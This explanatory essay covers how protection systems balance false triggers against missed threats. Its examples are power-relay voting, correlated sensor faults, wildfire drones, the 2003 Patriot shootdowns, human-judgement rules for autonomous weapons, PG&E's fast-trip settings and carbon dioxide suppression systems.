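Voting appeals to grid engineers because most relay errors are unneeded trips. In *Line Protection*, Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011) calculated its effect on a transmission line using fault trees, which combine the failure rates of individual components into a rate for the whole system. A basic scheme would trip the line needlessly about once every 43 years and would be unable to clear a fault quickly for about 22 hours a year. Adding a second complete set of equipment, with either set able to trip the line, would cut the 22 hours to 1.5 but increase unneeded trips to one every 37 years. Three complete sets with a two-of-three vote would reduce unneeded trips to about one every 1,100 years and the time without fast fault clearing to 1.4 hours a year.

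Most of those failure rates are estimates from experience or older literature, so the 1,100 years is only a guide to the size of the gain. The paper estimates that relays, engineering and wiring cost about $21,000 for the basic scheme and $50,000 for the voting scheme. Those figures assume the line already has enough batteries, communication channels and instrument transformers, which would cost much more to add.

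A fixed two-of-three rule is not always best. If any one of three relays can trip the line, and the relays have the error rates used above, the scheme misses almost no faults but trips on 5.9% of harmless disturbances. If half of all disturbances are faults that the scheme should clear, two-of-three voting does less harm overall only when an unneeded trip does more than about an eighth of the harm of a missed fault. An unneeded trip does much less harm than that on a lightly loaded network, but it can do much more on a network under strain.

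Bernabeu (2009), in *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining*, therefore proposed changing the rule with the condition of the network. A single relay can trip the line when the network is safe, but two of three must agree when it is stressed. In a later version, any one of the three can trip the line when the network is safe.

The information about stress comes from phasor measurement units, which use satellite time signals to measure voltages and currents at distant substations at the same instant. These measurements arrive too slowly to help a relay that must act within one to three cycles. Bernabeu therefore uses them only to choose the voting rule in advance. When a fault occurs, the relays vote on their own local measurements.

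Bernabeu had a computer learn when to switch. Using a detailed model of the Californian grid, with about 4,000 connection points, he simulated faults combined with hidden relay defects and ranked the results by severity. These simulations indicated that adaptive voting would help most on the line between the Midway and Vincent substations. He then generated many simulated network states, classed as stressed or safe, and gave them to an algorithm that builds decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests. The algorithm picked the measurements and cut-off values that best separated the two classes. The first test in the winter tree is on the current flowing between two other substations, Tesla and Los Banos. Bernabeu then pruned tests that added little accuracy.

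The winter and summer trees each misclassified about 1% of cases. Bernabeu also tested them on outages of generators, loads and lines that were not in the training data. All of these tests used simulations, so the trees' accuracy depends on how accurate the grid model is. The Brazilian operator's model was wrong about voltage in 2023, and a tree trained on a model with errors that large could classify a stressed network as safe.

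The vote itself takes very little time. NASPI, a joint initiative of the US Department of Energy, NERC and utilities, reported laboratory tests (2012) in which a separate controller counted the votes. The mean delay through the controller was 1.96 milliseconds with voting and 1.19 without it, and the longest was 3.18, less than a fifth of one cycle. Another arrangement, in which one relay collected the other relays' votes, added no delay but required changes to the relays' configuration.

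*Application of Advanced Wide Area Early Warning Systems with Adaptive Protection*, a report on a University of California project, describes a field test of the method. There seems to be no public record of a utility using it for routine protection. In a 2015 survey described in NASPI (2016), phasor measurements were most commonly used for monitoring and for analyzing past events, neither of which involves tripping a line. Bernabeu had expected resistance because the idea of relays that change their own settings "terrifies protection engineers". His scheme changes only how many relays must agree, not their settings.

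### Second looks at a wildfire

A firefighting drone has minutes to act, rather than the milliseconds a relay has, so it can go and collect new evidence first. All three finalists in the 2026 XPRIZE wildfire competition built their systems around collecting that evidence, as XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes.

Dryad's network of solar-powered sensors, hung among the trees, detects the combustion gases of a smouldering fire before there are flames. The system then sends an observation drone, which uses infrared imaging to locate the fire and rule out false alarms. After that, a different drone delivers the water.

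AURA Foresight, a British and Australian team, watches for smoke with cameras on towers. Its software estimates the smoke's source by projecting a line from the camera onto a map of the terrain, and refines the estimate with sightings from other towers. A small drone then flies out with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder, and image-recognition software separates fires from decoys. Larger drones attack the fire only after this check.

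The American defence company Anduril combines towers that detect infrared radiation with aircraft that scan from above. Its software merges their reports and determines whether there is a fire. If there is, the software sends the nearest suppression aircraft, which confirms the location with its own infrared sensor on the way and then drops balls of fire retardant.

| Team | Evidence that starts the response | What the second look adds | What it repeats |
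|---|---|---|---|
| Dryad | Combustion gases | Heat and a precise location | Very little |
| AURA Foresight | Visible smoke | Heat, distance and a close view | Some reliance on image recognition |
| Anduril | Mostly heat, from towers and aircraft | A closer view from another angle | Heat |

Dryad's second check is the most independent because gas from a passing engine will not appear as a hot spot on the ground. AURA Foresight's thermal camera can rule out dust or mist that looks like smoke, but the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* describes the team's monitoring as both optical and thermal. If the system already has thermal evidence when it sends the drone, the drone's camera adds less. Anduril's later looks can correct a mistaken location or a poor view, but they may not rule out a rock heated by the sun, which may be warm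 from every angle.

A barbecue is difficult for all three teams because it produces gas, smoke and heat. New kinds of measurement do not help much when the look-alike is a real fire. The system has to judge from the fire's size, shape and surroundings whether it is somewhere it should not be, and a close view may help more with that than another type of sensor.

XPRIZE gives the order of these steps but not how long they took. Flight probably took the most time. The competition area is about 700 square kilometres, according to the University of Bristol. If that area were a square with nine evenly spaced drone bases, the furthest point would be 6.2 km from a base. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would need 5.2 minutes to reach it. If a second drone left the same base with water only after the first had confirmed the fire, it would arrive 10.4 minutes after the alarm, past the competition's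 ten-minute limit. By then, a fire spreading evenly in all directions would cover four times the area it covered when the first drone arrived.

Launching both drones at once would remove most of that delay. The drone with the water could wait nearby while the other checked the fire, and a false trigger would waste only a flight. A gas suppression system takes a similar early step when it shuts off the ventilation on the first alarm. Anduril's approach also saves time because the aircraft that makes the final check already carries the retardant. Dryad instead tries to save time by detecting a fire while it is still smouldering.

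### When two sensors share a fault

Real detectors often err together, although the discussion of agreement so far has assumed that they err independently. Dust from building work can reach both smoke circuits in a computer room. Some flame detectors require infrared and ultraviolet sensors to agree, but a welding arc gives off both kinds of radiation, and AXA XL Risk Consulting lists it as a source of false alarms for both types of sensor.

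Correlation measures how far the errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If each detector has a false alarm rate f and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both respond to a harmless event is

f² + ρf(1−f)

When f is small, ρ is roughly the share of each detector's false alarms that come from a common cause. In the table, both detectors must respond before the system acts. Each still has a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and one event in 1,000 is still a real threat. The detectors' responses to real threats have the same correlation as their false alarms.

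| Correlation | Both respond to a harmless event | Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second confirms | Joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 12% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 51% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 4.5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes joint false alarms about six times as common as they would be if the detectors were independent. In the earlier illustration of a quick check, confirmation stopped being worth the delay once the check passed more than 27.5% of false triggers. These detectors reach that point at a correlation of about 0.26. Adding more detectors of the same kind does not solve the problem. If a common cause sets off every detector in 0.2% of harmless events, requiring ten detectors to agree will still produce false alarms in at least 0.2% of those events.

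Schweitzer and colleagues calculated the same kind of loss for relays. Their two-of-three scheme performs much worse when two of the sets share equipment.

| Two-of-three voting scheme | Hours a year unable to clear a fault quickly | Years between unneeded trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 1.4 | 1,100 |
| Two sets share a power supply | 1.9 | 350 |
| They also share a communication channel | 9.8 | 150 |
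| They also share instrument transformers | 12.8 | 98 |

The last scheme is still better than the basic one, which goes 43 years between unneeded trips, but more than nine-tenths of the benefit is lost. Separate equipment is not always enough either. The paper describes a remote control unit with two power supplies, one backing up the other, that left operators without up-to-date information during the 2003 blackout because the same rise in ground voltage had caused both supplies to fail.

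Settings are a more common shared fault than hardware. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an 18-month study of one utility's relays, in which settings and other human errors caused 45% of incorrect operations and relay failures caused 4.5%. Voting cannot correct a wrong setting that all three relays share. On the Sammis–Star line in 2003, for example, two more relays with the same zone 3 setting would also have voted to trip. When Schweitzer and colleagues included common errors in settings, design and hardware, the unprotected time for the fully separate voting scheme rose from 1.4 to 10.2 hours a year. Thorough testing and review of settings reduced it to 2.3 hours.

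Image-recognition software can have a similar weakness. If the tower's software and the drone's software were trained on the same photographs, and few of those showed steam vents, both may mistake steam for smoke. The drone would then repeat the tower's error, even though their cameras are in different places and have separate power supplies. A thermal measurement would help only if the software had not also learned to treat warm steam as fire.

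The usual remedy is to use checks that work differently, for example by pairing a distance relay with one that compares the currents at both ends of the line. Texas's grid operator advised against using two identical relay systems because one design defect could disable both. Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for a relay manufacturer, are less convinced. They point out that rival manufacturers often buy the same components, and they assume that staff make more settings errors when they have to learn two products.

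Different sensors also detect different threats, which is a problem for any rule that requires them to agree. Suppose only one of three relays is sensitive enough to detect a fault that draws little current. Under two-of-three voting, the line stays live even though that relay detected the fault. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore recommend that voting relays have the same sensitivity to such faults. A designer can follow that advice and still use different measuring principles, but must find sensors that detect the same threats and make different mistakes.

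## The case for requiring a human decision

A person makes different mistakes from a radar or a camera, so a human decision can be a more independent check than another sensor. A human decision is also slow, and its supporters want it mainly where an action would kill someone or could not be undone. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in 2019 that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires only that designs let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

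### Context and responsibility

One practical argument for requiring a human decision is that a person may know things no sensor measures, for example that a friendly squadron is due home or that the enemy has no missiles of the type on the screen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for the US Army for more than 35 years, makes this argument. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls the system's firing logic "brittle" because it cannot reliably handle ambiguous situations, so the operators have to handle them, "if they have the time and expertise to do so".

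The other argument concerns responsibility under the law of war, which imposes duties on people, not on equipment. A commander must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and can stand trial for the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold that law, argues that nobody can make these judgements without knowing roughly what a weapon will strike, and when and where. This argument would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than people do, because nobody would have decided on the particular killing.

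Requiring a human decision in order to catch false triggers can lead to a different design from requiring one so that someone is responsible. An exhausted operator who approves every shot can be held responsible but catches no false triggers. A commander who set a battery's limits the day before can also be held responsible for the battery's actions, without having seen any of the targets.

### Patriot before 2003

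Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It classifies them largely by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

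Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flew at that height, and a mistaken launch would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

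In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for a person to manage each interception. The Army came home confident in the system's automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about relying on it in a 1992 paper, which had no effect. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests also showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators' training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

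### Two friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, and the aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

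The crew could therefore have used what they knew about the context. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. But the crew had trained on generic threats, not on those Iraq was likely to send. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a minute is enough time for a radio call and ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen.

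After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. Its interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

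The standby arrangement introduced a human decision, but the same order meant both "prepare" and "fire". The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Reprimanding him would not have corrected the design or the training.

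### What the investigators concluded

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot therefore shot down only about one flight in 20,000, yet 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. Base rates again explain this, since nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

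The board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Interceptors engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and eight of the interceptions certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did. The board blamed the losses of aircraft on a chain of failures. The IFF equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries were often cut off from the wider air picture. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing IFF and setting safe corridors for returning aircraft.

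Hawley agreed that operators needed more control but thought their skill mattered more. The Army's inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. In Hawley's view, a battery with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in. He observed that the Army moved soldiers on before they became proficient, and that it emphasised drills when operators needed practice with confusing cases. The Army later changed the software and the command arrangements. Hawley and his colleagues warned before a 2006 test of the revised system that the crews' training was falling short, and in the test the system still shot at simulated friendly aircraft too often.

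Under the cost rule, Bertuccelli's rough values imply that a battery should fire at any track more than about 1% likely to be a real threat. In 2003, 82% of Patriot's targets were real threats, so firing was right on average. But the rule applies to each track separately, and someone who knew that Iraq was flying no aircraft would have judged the Tornado's track far less likely than average to be a threat. The value of a human check depends on whether the crew can pick out such tracks without losing time on the others.

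An automatic system's mistake can leave the system unusable as well as kill people, and Bertuccelli's figure for a mistaken launch also omits the harm of losing its use. After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Luckily, no more missiles came.

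### Approval, veto and advance authorisation

A person can control a weapon in three main ways: by approving each shot, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode; by vetoing shots the weapon would otherwise fire, as in Patriot's automatic mode; or by authorising fire in advance. With advance authorisation, a commander decides where the weapon may fire, for how long and at what types of target, and the weapon selects targets within those limits. The methods can be combined. For example, a battery can fire automatically at ballistic missiles but need approval to fire at aircraft.

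Air defence commanders also set a weapon control status, which tells crews how much identification they need before firing. American doctrine has three levels:

| Status | When a crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At anything not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order |

In effect, a commander uses the weapons control status to raise or lower the threshold for firing across a whole area before any track appears. A friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set is much safer under weapons tight than under weapons free. The self-defence exception is a weak point. In 2003 Patriot had no general air defence role and could fire only to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles, but its computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

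It is difficult for a crew to approve each shot in a fast or massed attack. Suppose 20 ballistic missiles arrive together, a minute after the battery first detects them, and the interceptors need 30 seconds of flight time. That leaves 30 seconds for decisions, so a crew that takes ten seconds to judge a track can approve three shots, and the other 17 missiles get through. If the crew has a veto instead, the battery can fire at all 20 tracks, assuming it has enough interceptors, but 17 of the shots go unexamined. A friendly aircraft among the tracks would have only a 15% chance of being examined if the crew picked tracks at random. Adding operators helps only if they can divide the tracks between them and work from the same picture of the sky.

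Hawley accepts this objection. He considers a high degree of automation clearly necessary against a saturation attack, one with enough missiles to overwhelm the defenders, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail. The same worry also applies to decisions made before the shot. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington about AI systems that help choose targets.

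Supporters of human judgement reply that a person can decide before the attack. A commander who expects missiles from one direction can authorise automatic fire at ballistic tracks from there for the next hour, keep friendly aircraft out of the area and require approval for everything else. This takes no time during the attack, and somebody has still weighed the risks and can answer for them. The ICRC's 2021 proposals rely heavily on such limits. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would limit other autonomous weapons' types of target, area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervision with time to intervene. Air defences that fire only at missiles could meet those conditions.

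But limits on target type work only if the system classifies targets correctly. On 2 April the battery was in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the false track fitted that category. A separate limit on area could have helped by keeping the F/A-18 away from anywhere the interceptor might search. Advance authorisation also has the same weakness as relay settings, because the commander must guess future conditions. A limit that was sensible in the morning may be dangerous by the afternoon if aircraft change routes, so short authorisations are safer than long ones.

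### What counts as human judgement under Directive 3000.09

All three forms of control can satisfy the directive, which does not require a person to approve each shot. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

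| Form of control | Usual class | Does it need the special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not for certain defensive uses, otherwise usually yes |
| Advance authorisation with no supervision | Autonomous | Yes, unless the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic and aimed at equipment |

The senior review requires three top officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces receive it. The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle, provided the weapons fire at objects and not at people. It also covers the defence of drones already on operations. A missile defence battery in automatic mode fits the exemption well, so the directive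 already allows for the argument from speed where it is strongest. Normally requiring human approval to fire does not exempt a weapon from review if it can be switched to full autonomy.

The directive requires every weapon, reviewed or not, to be designed to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Testing must cover realistic conditions and opponents who take countermeasures. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take itself. The standby arrangement of 2003 would probably have failed that last requirement. The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover relays or firefighting drones.

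Critics complain that "appropriate" can mean almost anything. The US mission to the UN defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship and a drone hunting vehicles in a town need different controls, but the vagueness makes the standard hard to enforce. Hawley had seen the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences, which nobody had defined clearly and which could in practice mean "a warm body" at the console.

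Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objects that the directive regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them and lets the Pentagon waive the senior review when military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Just Security identifies a gap in the definition of a target group. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target. A commander who approves an attack in advance remains responsible only as long as the situation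 still resembles the one they judged.

### The rules as of December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September and required yearly reviews after that. Its stated aims include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI systems controllable and respecting the chain of command. As of early December the revision seems not to have been made public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

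The order alarmed some Democrats in Congress. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how a revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily introduced systems to cause incidents, because one incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. On that view, a spoofed trigger could do more political than military damage, much as the loss of two aircraft in 2003 sidelined the Patriot batteries.

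The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes provisions that would write the existing senior review into law and make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft also bars autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Some of the language comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that he wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

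The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the bill's more useful parts, because near misses would give investigators many more cases to learn from. Grid companies have years of figures on relay misoperations, whereas the 18% figure for Patriot comes from 11 engagements in a single war. However, the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive opponents, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

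The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and Liang describes the Senate provisions' path to final passage as uncertain.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it plans for a new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

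Other governments have their own standards. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's principle of appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. None of these standards specifies whether a human veto is enough, or how long before an attack a commander may make the decision.

International talks have not settled this either. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The UN wanted a binding agreement by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft from the convention's expert group. But the group works by consensus, so a few governments can delay an agreement. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet,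 largely because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

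## The case for making a mistaken action cheap

Second sensors and human approval reduce the number of mistaken actions. Designers can also make each mistake less harmful. Suppose a missed threat does 100 units of harm. If a mistaken action also does 100, the system should act only when the probability of a real threat is above 50%. If a mistaken action does only 5, that threshold falls to 5/105, or about 5%.

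The quality of the evidence matters less when a mistaken action does little harm. Suppose one engineer thinks a threat is 20% likely to be real and another thinks it is 60% likely. If a mistaken action would do as much harm as stopping a real threat would prevent, only the second engineer would act. If it would do a twentieth as much harm, both would act. Designers can reduce the harm by making the action easy to undo, delaying the harmful part of it, or starting with a weaker action.

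### Automatic reclosing

When lightning strikes an overhead power line, current can arc across an insulator to the tower. The arc is a real short circuit, but once a breaker cuts the current, the hot gas disperses and the insulator works again. A branch that brushes the wires and falls clear also causes a temporary fault. Engineers commonly estimate that 70% to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary.

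Automatic reclosing takes advantage of this:

1. The relay detects a fault and the breaker opens at once.
2. The breaker stays open while the arc dies out. The wait is often under a second on a high-voltage line and can be up to about 30 seconds on a local one.
3. The breaker closes again. If the fault has gone, the power stays on.
4. If the fault is still there, the relay trips the breaker again. Equipment on local lines may try once or twice more, with longer waits. After the last attempt the breaker locks open until a crew has dealt with the fault.

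In one often-reprinted set of utility figures, the first attempt restored power after about 83% of trips, the second after another 10% and the third after just over 1%. The other 5% or so ended with the breaker locked open.

Reclosing is a way to check after acting instead of before. If a relay trips a healthy line by mistake, the line is usually back within seconds and customers notice a flicker. But if the false trigger persists, as when the relay misclassifies an overload as a distant fault, the line may trip again as soon as it closes.

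If a fault on a power line is real and lasting, reclosing the circuit to check it does harm. A wire lying on the ground gets a burst of current before the first trip and another at each attempt to reclose. In dry grass, any of these bursts could start a fire. Californian utilities therefore switch off reclosing on lines in fire-prone areas when the fire risk is high. Utilities also switch it off while crews work on live wires, and usually on underground cables, where damaged insulation does not recover.

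### Fast-trip settings

With reclosing off, a trip that would have caused a flicker can cause an outage of hours, because a crew normally has to inspect the line before turning it back on. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves most of northern and central California, has turned reclosing off and also set its lines to trip faster. The company had strong reason to accept more outages, because one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people.

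A protective device on a local power line normally waits briefly so that a fuse closer to the fault can act first, and only the few customers beyond the fuse lose power. With fast-trip settings, the device doesn't wait, so less energy reaches the fault but everyone beyond the device loses power. PG&E turns these settings on only where its forecasts show enough fire risk. This fits the threshold rule, because a missed fault does far more harm on a hot, dry day.

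PG&E began testing the settings in 2021. They now cover 46,000 miles of line and about two million customers, according to the *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) by Filsinger Energy Partners, the consultancy that monitors the company's safety for the state regulator. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report 6* (2025).

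| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip outages | 2,379 | 2,263 | 2,820 |
| Customer interruptions | 2.08 million | 1.97 million | 2.31 million |
| Different customers affected | 770,441 | 726,708 | 917,227 |
| Average interruption, in minutes | 176 | 193 | 150 |
| Reportable ignitions on lines with the settings on | 31 | 22 | 47 |

About half of the customers on these lines lost power at least once in 2024. Filsinger Energy Partners report that in 2025 the number of outages stayed fairly stable, ignitions on these lines fell to their lowest level in the four years, and the average interruption fell to 137 minutes.

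In its *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026), PG&E estimates that the settings, together with a newer system that detects fallen wires, have cut the ignition rate in high-risk weather by 69% compared with earlier years. The estimate for 2024 alone was 65%. Both are before-and-after comparisons that adjust for weather, but PG&E was also burying lines, insulating wires and cutting back trees. The company attributes the recent decline mainly to fast tripping and planned shut-offs, though the other work probably contributed. The monitor relied largely on PG&E's own data.

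If the 65% reduction applied to every reportable ignition on these lines in 2024, there would have been about 134 without the settings instead of 47. By this rough estimate, there were about 32 outages and 66,000 customer-hours without power for each of the 87 ignitions avoided. These figures overstate the disruption the settings caused, because many of the faults would have cut off some customers anyway.

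Whether that is a good trade depends on a few very large fires. PG&E's equipment started 147 fires in the state's high-threat districts in 2024, and 137 of them burned less than ten acres. One burned 19,195 acres but destroyed no buildings. It is hard to justify the settings by the typical fire, but preventing another Camp Fire would easily justify them.

The fallen-wire system gives a more direct estimate of how often a trip is useful. It tripped lines 217 times in 2025, and engineers who reviewed the trips judged that 45 of them (21%) had probably prevented an ignition. At that rate, the trips are worthwhile if an ignition does more than about four times as much harm as an outage. In 2024 the share was only 15% (55 of 360). The Independent Safety Monitor attributes many of that year's trips to faulty software, which PG&E and the manufacturer have been updating.

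### Adjusting the settings

PG&E has since tried to make each fast trip less disruptive. Between 2023 and 2025 it installed 507 switching devices to divide lines into shorter sections, so that each trip cuts off fewer people. In 2025 it also began turning the fast-trip settings on and off more often as the fire risk changed. Previously, on about a third of its inland lines, the settings stayed on for the whole peak season once the risk first rose high enough.

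Another change restored some of the benefit the company lost by switching off reclosing. In a 2025 trial, crews could re-energise a line without inspecting it first if they checked the current weather and found that rain had lowered the fire risk. They did this successfully 11 times, ending two outages in under five minutes and the other nine in an average of 21 minutes.

Re-energising a power line too soon is still dangerous when a person decides to do it. Of 39 ignitions that PG&E investigated from March to September 2025, Filsinger Energy Partners attribute five to crews re-energising a line that still had a fault after a tree or branch touched it. Inspecting the line does not always prevent this, because crews can miss the damage.

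For the worst fire weather, PG&E is testing even faster trips on ten circuits in 2026, cutting the time to clear a fault from nine cycles to four. If the current is the same, the energy released is proportional to the time, so the change cuts it by five-ninths. The company chose the trial after finding that 11 of 20 ignitions in such weather had occurred where devices waited more than 60 milliseconds. Twenty ignitions are too few to prove that faster trips would help, but the physics supports the change. Because faster trips may also cut power to more people, PG&E is adding sensors and on-call staff to shorten the outages.

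An hour without power after a fast trip is more harmful than an hour of planned shut-off because customers get no warning. The California Public Utilities Commission's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2025) acknowledges that advance notice is impossible and that the commission has issued little formal guidance on fast-trip settings. Local energy agencies and rural counties asked the commission for rules in 2022, over the objections of the three large utilities. The commission held a workshop the next year and closed the wider proceeding in December 2024.

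Batteries also make a mistaken trip less harmful. PG&E gave customers more than 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones in 2025, but roughly 107,000 customers had five or more outages on fast-trip lines in 2024.

### Carbon dioxide systems

If a fire-suppression system releases carbon dioxide by mistake, it can kill people, and no later action can undo that. The gas puts out a fire by displacing oxygen. To flood a room, the system has to raise the gas's concentration to at least 34%, twice the level at which a person can lose consciousness within a minute.

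In *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 72 deaths and 145 injuries in 51 incidents since 1975. Accidental exposure during maintenance or testing was the largest known cause. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues safety alert engine room C02 systems* describes a later warning from the US Coast Guard, whose inspectors had been present at two accidental releases on ships.

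In July 1998 a system at a federal laboratory in Idaho released its gas while workers were shutting off a building's power for maintenance. Staff had disabled the system at its control panel but had not physically blocked the gas. The warning alarm did not sound. One worker died and several others were badly hurt.

With an alarm and a countdown before the gas is released, a false trigger causes an evacuation instead of a death. An abort switch lets someone who can see that there is no fire delay the release, usually only for as long as they keep pressing. It suits gases that people can breathe briefly better than carbon dioxide, because whoever is holding the switch may be in the room if the switch fails. A lock-out valve closes the gas pipe while people work in the room, so even a faulty panel cannot release the gas.

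A countdown, however long, protects people only if they can get out. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, investigated the death of an employee in a locked vault where a single device sounded the alarm and released carbon dioxide at the same moment. The system could discharge only when the vault door was shut, which kept the gas in but also meant that anyone inside during a release was behind a closed door.

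These protections also give a real fire more time to grow. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output grows with the square of its age, so a fire detected after 60 seconds would be 2.25 times as powerful after a 30-second countdown. The delay is usually justified to save lives, but less so in a room that nobody enters. A lock-out valve can stop the system from acting on a fire at all if workers forget to reopen it, so the control panel should show clearly that the valve is closed.

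### Foam in aircraft hangars

Many American hangars have systems that cover the floor with foam. The national hangar standard, NFPA 409, has required foam in most large hangars since 1985, because water alone had never proved effective against a large fire in spilled fuel. But foam can ruin aircraft, and people submerged in it can become disoriented and suffocate.

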